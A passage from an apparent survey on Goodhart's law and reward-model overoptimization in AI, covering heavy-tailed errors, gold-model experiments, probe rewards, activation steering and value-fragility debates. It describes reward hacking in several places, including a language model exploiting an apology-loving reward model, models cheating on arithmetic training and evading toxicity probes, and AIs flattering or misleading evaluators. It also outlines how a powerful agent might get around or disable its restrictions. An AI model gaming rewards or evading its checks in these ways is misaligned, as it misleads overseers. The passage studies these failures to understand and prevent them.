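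*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies this formula to language-model systems that test possible changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. The paper shows that the curse can occur with just one candidate. Suppose a change makes the system worse by 1 point, the test has noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the system accepts any change that appears to help. The system will accept this change about 16% of the time. In those cases the test overstates the change by 1.53 points on average, so a loss of 1 point looks like a gain of about half a point.

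With more candidates the overestimate grows, but so does V:

| Number of candidates | V of the winner, random noise | V of the winner, worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | −0.72 |

When the noise is the same size for every option, the option with the highest U is still the best choice, and the only mistake is to take its score at face value, which people can correct by discounting it. In the worked example, discounting the winner's score wouldn't help, because another option is better. Both problems arise when choosing basketball players by height. A very tall player is usually good, though not as good as you'd predict from height alone. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, would have been a poor choice, because he needed leg braces to walk.

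Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of extremal Goodhart. In *model insufficiency*, one relationship holds everywhere, but people have learned too simple a version of it. They might fit a straight line to a curve because the bend was too slight to notice in their data. In a *change of regime*, people may have learned the relationship correctly where they looked, but a different one holds elsewhere. Wind speed, for example, rises with height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. More data from the same range might reveal a slight bend, but measurements near the ground may contain no trace of what happens higher up.

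Their other two variants don't depend on extreme scores. In *causal Goodhart*, someone changes the measure without changing the thing it is meant to track, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. Hibbard's machine would do this if it wired people's faces into permanent smiles. In *adversarial Goodhart*, other agents exploit the measure for their own ends, as spammers do with spam filters. A single failure can involve several variants.

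The optimizer's curse can also push a search out of the domain. Yudkowsky gives an example in which an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 100. None of the estimates is biased, yet the agent will pick a bad action about 90% of the time, because at least one of the five noisier estimates will usually be far too high. Yudkowsky uses the name *Goodhart's curse* for the general pattern, in which optimising a proxy U selects for places where U is higher than the true value V. This can happen even if the agent isn't looking for loopholes, because it chooses high scores, and those are especially likely where U is unreliable.

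### Heavy-tailed errors

If large errors are common enough, the optimizer's curse can eliminate the gain in V. Suppose $U = V + X$, where the error X is independent of V. Selection then means drawing a random situation from those where U is above a threshold $t$, and raising $t$ makes the selection stronger.

The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A normal distribution is *light-tailed* because this happens very fast. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-cx}$. Financial returns are a standard example.

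Suppose V has a standard normal distribution, and an option has $U = 10$. If the error X is also standard normal, the combination $V = 5$ and $X = 5$ is about 72 billion times as likely as $V = 0$ and $X = 10$, because two fairly rare events together are much more likely than one extremely rare one. If the density of X instead falls off like $x^{-4}$, then $V = 0$ and $X = 10$ is about 17,000 times as likely as $V = 5$ and $X = 5$, so the high score almost certainly comes from an unusually large error on an ordinary option.

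Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. With independent errors, the average V of the selected options falls back to the average over all options if three conditions hold:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. For large $x$, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed $x$ as a single error is.
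- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some $p > 1$, $t^p \Pr(V > t) / \Pr(X > t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows.

The good result also requires X and V to be independent. If they are, $\Pr(X > t+1)/\Pr(X > t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows (as it does for normal errors), and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, then the average V of the selected options grows without limit.

Errors with an exponential tail fall between these cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) combines them with a V spread evenly between 0 and 1, and finds that stronger selection raises V for a while and then makes no further difference. With errors that have a power-law tail, such as $x^{-3.5}$, V rises at first and then drops back sharply. The paper suggests a rough limit on how selective to be with power-law errors. If the correlation between U and V is 0.99,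 selection should go no further than the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if V has a heavier tail than the error, a very high score usually means a very high V.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof that, when errors are independent, selecting for high U can never make the average V worse than that of a random option. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, since at worst the search wastes effort. The outcome can still be disastrous if a random option would be.

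### Errors that depend on V

Independent noise is a poor model of many of the errors people worry about. For example, an expert's mistakes in judging ordinary research proposals may look like noise. But if an AI searches for the proposals that the expert will rate highest, it may find ones that flatter or mislead the expert, and these may not be any good. The size of the error and V then both depend on the kind of proposal.

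Kwa and colleagues say that their independence assumption seems to be false in practice, and they show that weakening it can undo the good result. In their counterexample, V is standard normal, and errors are normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1. Everywhere else there are no errors at all. This proxy is more accurate than one with the same noise everywhere, but it is worse to optimise. The easiest way to get $U = 10$ is now an ordinary V with a large error, because a V of 10 is far rarer. However strong the selection, the average V approaches a limit instead of growing forever. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, the top of the noisy range, but the gain is capped either way.)

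Selection can also do harm when the errors depend on V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which extreme errors are more common when V is lower, and the average V of the selected items falls without limit as selection gets stronger. Checking the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem, because the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of V.

They also simulate a recommendation system whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the system underestimates this effect, though its correlation with the true goal is 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, gets only 986 on the true goal, while another version gets 56,539. This is a toy simulation, but the error has a realistic cause, which is that the system changes the people it serves.

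Light tails don't guarantee safety once errors depend on V. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a case where low values of V come with larger errors and selection drives V to its minimum, with a lighter tail making V fall faster. But it also shows that if V and the error are jointly normal and V varies more than the error, V keeps rising under selection even when the two are correlated.

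To study the tails of real reward models' scores, Kwa and colleagues used two open models to score 30,000 random strings each, and had one of them also score 16,000 responses from a chat model. Two of the three sets of scores looked roughly normal, and the third was ambiguous. A directed search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme either. These are the tails of U, which only suggest what the tails of the error are like. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of V, more optimisation should keep helping, but earlier experiments with reward models had found that it eventually hurts. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on V.

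### When maximising a proxy is the right choice

Armstrong has questioned whether people are justified in expecting V to be low at the extremes. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers an agent that knows U, but knows nothing about V except that it may differ from U. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel on average, so the agent's best estimate of V is U, and it should maximise U.

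In the worked example, another possible target is $V' = 2U - V$. Like V, it equals U up to 3. Beyond 3 it equals $4x - 9$, so it rises faster than U. With a million candidates, the typical winner is worth −0.72 under V and 10.44 under V′. Someone who thought the two targets equally likely would expect 4.86, which is the winner's score under U, and so should search as hard as possible.

Hardly anyone would think goals like V′ are as likely as real goals. Armstrong imagines a nail factory where U counts straight pieces of metal and V counts real nails. V′ would then be twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. So anyone who expects Goodhart failure already knows something about V, and Armstrong suggests giving that knowledge to the agent. If the agent knows that maximising U would be worse for V than some default behaviour, it can rule out more than half of the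 possible errors, and it should no longer simply maximise U.

That seems right, but it may not help much. One reply under the post points out that the agent could switch to a quite different policy that also has an inflated score. In the example with a shared budget of 20, the agent can't work out where to stop just from knowing that U leaves something out. It should stop at $x = 10$ if $y$ is 10, but it shouldn't start at all if people have already used up the budget.

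*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a different example, in which a robot stands between a left square and a right square. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to people wanting it in the left square and 49.9% to their wanting it in the right one. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, because going back and forth would leave it in the middle half the time and reduce its expected reward from about 0.5 per turn to 0.25. Before knowing which square was likelier, people on either side would have agreed to a policy of staying in the likelier one, even though the result looks like a classic case of a proxy taking over because of a tiny difference in probability.

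Armstrong concludes that we shouldn't be too afraid of maximisation when the agent

- weighs all its hypotheses about V by their probability, instead of acting on the likeliest one;
- includes the right hypothesis, without giving it an unfairly low probability;
- puts the hypotheses on a common scale, so that one that happens to allow enormous scores doesn't dominate;
- takes account of diminishing returns, if V has them.

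Diminishing returns make a surprisingly large difference to the robot's best policy. If each further turn in a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the robot does best to keep returning to both squares. Armstrong thinks human values also have diminishing returns, so a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both.

Armstrong thinks the hardest condition to meet is that the learner's hypotheses include the right one. A learner biased towards simple rules will favour a proxy that is simpler than what people want, and the right hypothesis may be missing, as it was for the KWIK learner and the lions.

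### Whether slightly wrong values lead to worthless outcomes

Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that human value is *fragile*. On this view, a powerful system whose goals leave out just one important thing could produce a future worth almost nothing. If its goals left out boredom, for instance, people might spend eternity repeating one ideal experience.

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that extremal Goodhart is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that values have to be exactly right. The argument assumes that in a large enough space of possibilities, slightly wrong values are no longer correlated with the right ones. Maximising the slightly wrong values then gives no information about the right ones, so we should expect the result to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith replies that the argument isn't airtight,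 and that its supporters need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples, such as removing consciousness from the future, are rather particular kinds of "slightly different" and not typical small errors.

Carlsmith worries most that the argument applies to people too. It covers any difference in values, however small, and no two people have exactly the same values. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with perfect experiences in a simulation, which Yudkowsky counts as a way of losing everything. Taken to its conclusion, the argument would imply that each person should regard a future shaped by anyone else as worthless, and perhaps even one shaped by themselves a year from now.

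Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes for that stretch. After that they split, and one goes to Richmond while another goes to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Similarly, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday cases with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. At the extremes they disagree, because classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it so that nothing could suffer.

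Carlsmith doesn't accept this, and thinks that many people would do far better than a system with arbitrary goals. If that's correct, people can sometimes survive small differences in values even under extreme optimisation, and the reason might also apply to some AIs. One possible reason is that people's selfish wants may level off once they have plenty, which leaves room for what other people want. Carlsmith asks whether an AI's values could level off too.

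In the worked example, if U stopped rising at 3, about 1,350 of the million candidates would tie for first place. Picking one of them at random would give an average V of 2.43 instead of −0.72. If U stopped rising at 4, the average would be only 0.55. To choose the right level, the developers would need to know roughly where the domain ends.

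## Experiments in which a learned concept was optimised

Researchers can get a rough idea of where a concept's domain ends by optimising the concept and looking at the results. They have done this with image classifiers, reward models and concepts inside language models.

### Pictures that maximise a category

An image classifier turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each category, such as "dog". The score changes smoothly with the pixels, so software can calculate which small changes would raise it, make them, and repeat until the score is very high. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, explains the method using GoogLeNet, a network trained on a large set of labelled photographs. The software can maximise the score of a category or the activation of a single neuron. A variant called DeepDream maximises the sum of the squared activations of a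 whole layer, which exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to in the picture. In 2015, Google engineers applied this to photographs of clouds, and animals appeared in the images.

If the search starts from random noise and can change any pixel, it produces a picture full of fine, meaningless patterns that get a very high score, instead of a dog. These patterns seem closely related to the tiny changes that made a classifier label a panda a gibbon. A longer search also brings out some of what the neuron really detects, but the noise still dominates. Nobody fully understands why, but part of the reason seems to be that some layers skip positions or merge neighbouring values, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the calculated changes.

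To get recognisable pictures, researchers restrict the search in one of these ways:

- They penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the picture at every step. This removes the noise but also discourages real edges.
- They shift, rotate or resize the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep a high score.
- They search only among pictures that a second network, trained on real images, can generate. These look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the classifier and which from the second network.

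The restrictions change the set $A$ of pictures that the search can reach, but they don't change the classifier, so $U$ stays the same. Very few arrangements of pixels look like photographs, and an unrestricted search ends up among the ones that don't. If a restricted search produces a convincing picture of a dog, that is some evidence that the classifier works on realistic pictures, but not that it works on anything else.

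The picture the search finds also depends on the path it takes. If the software describes pictures by their frequencies instead of their pixels, each picture's score stays the same, but the search may end at a different high-scoring picture.

The pictures can also reveal mistakes that are hard to notice with ordinary photographs. When Google's engineers maximised "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with part of an arm attached, presumably because few training pictures showed a dumbbell without somebody lifting it. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers searched for several different pictures that activated it, they found that it responded mostly to the texture of fur. A photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour also activated it. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. Strong restrictions on the pictures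 make such findings harder to trust, because a generator trained on photographs might draw an arm next to a dumbbell whether or not the classifier responds to arms.

Even the choice of which number to maximise makes a difference. A classifier gives category $k$ a raw score $z_k$ and then turns the raw scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose "dog", "cat" and "car" all have a raw score of 2, so each has a probability of one third. If the search lowers "cat" and "car" to −1, the probability of "dog" rises to 91%, though the picture contains no more evidence of a dog than before. The article reports that maximising the raw score produces better pictures than maximising the probability. It says the usual explanation is that the search can raise a probability by lowering the other scores, but adds that probabilities may also be harder to optimise.

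### A "gold" model in place of people

Anyone can see when a search for dogs has produced noise, but finding out when a reward model fails requires people to judge a very large number of answers, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of the human judges. They treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as the intended target V. The gold model compared pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Each smaller model served as a proxy U. They then optimised a language model against the proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and used the gold model to check the results.

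Both scores rose at first. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy's score went on rising.

To measure the optimisation pressure, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which tells how far the optimised model $\pi$ has moved from the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two models are identical. For best-of-n they calculated it as $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the change in the gold score:

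$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both constants depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

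With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-n formula gives:

| Responses per prompt | KL | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 15.99 | 0.00 |

Here the best of 60,000 responses is about as good as the best of 4. The decline appears only at large $n$ because KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the number of responses. A test of up to 100 responses would show only improvement, and even at 1,000 the gain is only about 5% below its peak.

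Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000 and then checked it with $n$ up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the results they used to choose it.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again through over-optimisation, so the same KL can mean quite different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. The methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy's score, though the gold score rose higher under reinforcement learning before declining.

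Larger proxies did better, with higher peak gold scores and a $\beta$ that fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

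Gao and colleagues optimised language models of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started out better and so had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large.

They think the decline is mainly due to extremal Goodhart, one of Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, because independent, normally distributed noise would never reverse the gains. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better. The language model then ends up writing answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen such long answers in other experiments. This is a plausible explanation of the curves, but the experiment doesn't distinguish extremal Goodhart from errors that depend on V in some other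 way.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much people could gain by retraining the proxy along the way, as Christiano and colleagues did with their simulated robots. Suppose the developers split a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and fit a fresh proxy before each one. Each stage then contributes

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right),$$

and the $k$ stages together give $\beta d \log k$ more than a single long stage would. Going from one stage to two helps exactly as much as going from two to four, so the returns diminish. The calculation assumes that the distances add up and that every fresh proxy is as good in its new region as the first one was at the start. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

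It is easier to score well on a gold model than to satisfy people. The proxies were trained on the gold model's scores and later evaluated against them, so the experiment leaves out any difference between the choices people make and what they want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also worry that reward models resemble one another too closely. If the gold model and a proxy make the same mistake, the gold score won't reveal it.

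### Newer reward models

Reward models have improved much since 2022, but the pattern persists. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance under best-of-N sampling still usually rises and then falls as N grows, and that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

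Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests whether this helps prevent overoptimisation, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses. Quality still declined with further optimisation, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. The trained model still has to generalise from a limited set of comparisons, so it also depends on a learned concept.

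*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. During reinforcement learning, the language model kept apologising, which earned inflated rewards, and the training run collapsed.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the largest recent test of Gao and colleagues' design, examined how much the amount of data matters. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had them choose among N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192. They recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any N.

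This peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. For the smallest proxy, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, while growth proportional to $M$ accounted for only 57.1%. A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root comes from the larger proxies. Under either formula, extra data brings sharply diminishing returns. The pattern also held when added noise flipped about a third of the labels.

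Aouad and colleagues explain it with a simple model. Every possible response has its own gold score, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and reveals nothing about the rest. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than choose the best of $2M$ responses, and the best of that many normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above average. Their full result limits the gain to

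$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. As $K$ grows, the first term stops being the smaller one. After that, more optimisation can't raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit.

Real reward models generalise, so what they learn from one polite answer helps them to score another. The simple model leaves this out, so its close match with the experiments is a little surprising. The model also gives only an upper limit on the gain, and doesn't predict how far quality falls when a flawed proxy is optimised too much. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with a language model trained on the proxy's scores.

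Some newer reward models write out a judgement before they score a response. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), larger judges of this kind and larger language models were both associated with better results. The researchers warn against calling this a general law because they fitted six coefficients to only 16 configurations. They also used the same learned evaluator to score the models and to choose which version of each to report, so the optimizer's curse may have inflated the scores.

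### Probes as a training reward

A probe reads a concept from a network's activations, and developers can use its output as a reward. Prasad and colleagues' full system cut false claims by 58%, a figure they break into three parts. Training alone reduced Gemma's false claims by 10%. Another 13 percentage points came from Gemma retracting or correcting false claims that the probes had flagged. The remaining 35 points came from placing these corrections in the text as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

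The reward probes held up in several checks. With best-of-N sampling from the untrained Gemma, results were still improving at N = 256, where the probes beat Gemma's own written ratings by nearly 15 percentage points. When the researchers ran the probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy, they picked out good corrections about as well as before. The researchers also checked whether Gemma had simply learned to say less, and found that its answers averaged 63.6 checkable claims before training and 63.4 afterwards.

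These results come from 360 training steps, a fairly modest amount of optimisation, and Prasad and colleagues say that more training might change the outcome. The same grading tools supplied the probes' training labels and most of the final evaluation, so any mistake the grader makes consistently would count as success, although the researchers audited samples by hand. In rare cases, the text degenerated when the system inserted many or severe corrections into an answer, because the insertions had pushed the model far from anything it normally writes.

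Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of training on a probe that had been trained to detect toxic replies in the activations of Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google. They checked whether the probe still worked after this training by measuring its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen toxic reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

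In one method, the model wrote five replies to each comment, the probe picked the least and most toxic, and the model was trained to prefer the least toxic. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe's AUC afterwards was still 0.977. In the other method, training directly minimised a quantity that included the probe's score, so the model's activations could change in any way that lowered the score. The researchers used this method while training the model on toxic comments. Toxicity rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the probe, and the AUC of the probes used in training fell from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958. New probes trained afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy.

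Wehner and Fritz suggest that the first method preserves the probe because the model has to keep distinguishing good replies from bad ones. A simpler explanation may be that the method hardly optimises the probe. It used the probe only to choose among five replies from the original model, never to score anything the model wrote later. The results are also noisy. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so a single reply shifts the rate by one percentage point. Depending on the training set-up, the related studies they cite found either that models trained against a detector learned to evade it or that the models really improved.

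A very accurate probe can still make a bad reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly, so V is known. Yeung and Ramaswamy first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with the program's verdict as the reward. A simple probe could then tell almost perfectly from the model's activations whether its solution was correct. But when they added the same probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. The same happened with a model three times as large. The probe had been accurate on the activations the model produced before the probe's score was rewarded, and training on the probe changed which activations the model produced.

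Other researchers use a network's internals for only part of the reward. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) starts from the observation that different internal processes can produce the same text and so earn the same reward. Its small reward model (about 46 million parameters) scores patterns in the language model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on earlier ones. This score adjusts the ordinary reward for the task. *SAEPO* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers train it in advance and freeze it, then use its features only to decide how much credit each word in an answer gets. Errors in the features can therefore do less harm than when a feature's score is itself the goal.

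### Steering harder and harder

Developers can also push a model along a concept's direction without training it. This is called *steering*. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer and $v$ is the direction, steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, and the strength $\alpha$ plays the part of optimisation pressure. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the constant in Gao and colleagues' curves.)

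Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what should happen as $\alpha$ grows and then tested it on eleven language models. To find the direction for "joy", for example, they averaged the activations from 500 joyful texts and subtracted the average from 500 texts without that instruction. In the simplified language model that they analyse, steering has an easily stated effect. It multiplies the probability of each possible next word $z$ by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

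$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Here $M(z)$ measures how much more likely the word is in texts that have the concept than in texts that don't. A word's probability rises as long as its $M$ is above the current average, but steering keeps raising that average. Suppose there are only three words, with $M$ equal to 0 for "fine", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic":

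| Strength $\alpha$ | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

As steering gets stronger, "happy" first becomes more likely, then less likely as "ecstatic" replaces it. With strong enough steering, the model would answer everything with "ecstatic". The same formula describes an idealised form of reinforcement learning with $M$ as the reward, which is why strong steering and strong optimisation go wrong in similar ways.

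The eleven real models mostly behaved as predicted. Most of the words that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tracked rose and then fell in probability, while a few kept climbing. Another language model judged which responses showed the concept, and the share that did mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, punctuation marks became the most likely to come next and the output became incoherent.

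Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. In the simplified model, the damage from weak steering grows with $\alpha^2$, so doubling the strength makes it about four times as bad. The real models showed the same U-shaped curve around $\alpha = 0$. At very high strengths the damage levelled off, because the models' output no longer depended on the prompt. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size, so adding a large steering vector shrinks the prompt's part. If the activation $h$ has length 10, the steering vector $v$ has length 1 and the two are at right angles, then after rescaling the prompt's part has a relative length of about 0.71 at $\alpha = 10$ and only 0.10 at $\alpha = 100$. At $\alpha = 200$, the likeliest next words for "joy" included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". A concept detector would give text made of such words a very high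 score, even though a user who asked for a cheerful answer wouldn't want it.

Other studies measured the trade-off. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), researchers steered a model towards seven types of question. Stronger steering brought the output closer to the intended type in all seven cases, and the match score rose above 0.9 out of 1 in four of them, but high strengths made the output less fluent and damaged its format. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a sharper breakdown in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba. Only 63 of 313 responses were coherent at a strength of 3, and only 4 at a strength of 5.

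These numbers don't carry over to other models, or even to other layers of the same model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares layers 22 and 24 of a model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers scaled their steering to the typical size of each layer's activations, so the same setting pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24 as at layer 22, and the text became incoherent.

More selective steering can extend the useful range. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty and compassion. Uniform steering made the text less coherent at high strengths, while two more targeted methods changed the activations less and harmed coherence less.

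### Stronger optimisers than these

All of these experiments used limited optimisation, and it isn't clear how far their results extend. Gao and colleagues successfully extrapolated from 1,000 responses to 60,000, but that raises the KL divergence only from about 6 to 10. They advise caution about extrapolating further. Their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the researchers expect the curves may not hold for models that can.

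A weak model may also never show the failures that matter most. The blog post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning on simple arithmetic, in which the model cheated only in lazy and obvious ways. It almost never produced subtler cheats, so training could not reinforce them. The lack of subtle cheating in such a test is therefore only weak evidence that a more capable model would not cheat subtly.

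*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) argues that the problem is more fundamental than scale. It examines what kind of test could provide evidence about the claim that almost any goal, if an agent pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. It takes no position on whether the claim is true.

Under their method, a test of an argument about AI has to include whatever the argument relies on. Similarly, if Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, Alice can't answer him with a model in which the Moon stands still, however carefully she builds it.

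The argument for extinction runs roughly as follows. People can't specify perfectly what they value. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources, and people depend on those surroundings to live. Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful agent, because it can work through other people, build helpers, disable the restrictions or use something its designers didn't know about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that an informative test environment must meet all of these conditions:

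- Things people care about, such as happiness or harm, are not basic building blocks of the environment. A game with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" would fail.
- The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The agent has at least one of the four ways round its restrictions.
- The designers have at least tried to make the environment a reasonably accurate model of reality.

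Classifying photographs meets the first condition but not the second, because nothing in a photograph can be taken apart and used. The reward-model experiments also fall short, because a language model that writes responses for a fixed gold model to score has no access to that model or the people who built it, and the worst possible outcome is a low score.

Each condition makes the environment more complicated. To prove anything about it, researchers would also have to work out what a near-perfect agent would do there, which they can do for simple games but not for anything like the real world. They could instead build powerful agents and watch them, but if the argument is right, doing so is dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect this kind of risk, if it is real.

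This is a good reason not to be reassured when nothing terrible happens in a simple test, but it doesn't make a terrible outcome more likely. It also applies only to one argument about unlimited optimisation, which Kovarik and colleagues point out may never be achievable. Less drastic failures do show up in simple settings, as the apologising chatbot did. Kovarik and colleagues also think researchers may be able to split the larger question into parts and study each one in a manageable model. One question of that kind is how much optimisation a reward model of a given size can withstand, which Gao and colleagues measured without an environment in which anyone could be harmed.

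## How error bars on a concept are computed and how well they hold

Gao and colleagues could check their reward models against a gold model. Outside an experiment there is no gold model, so people would like another way to know where a concept's domain of validity ends before a system leaves it. One idea is to attach an *error bar* to each score, an estimate of how wrong the score may be in that situation. If the error bars were reliable, a system could keep to situations where they were small.

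### Noise and ignorance

Suppose a reward model gives each of two answers a 50% chance of being preferred. People may be evenly split between them, in which case more comparisons would only confirm the estimate. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, or noise in the labels. Or the answers may be in a style missing from the reward model's training data, and a few hundred more comparisons might move the estimate for one of them to 90%. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

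A single number can't separate the two, but several models of the same concept can. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give the usual formula, which splits the variance of a predicted label $\hat y$ across models $\theta$ that all fit the examples:

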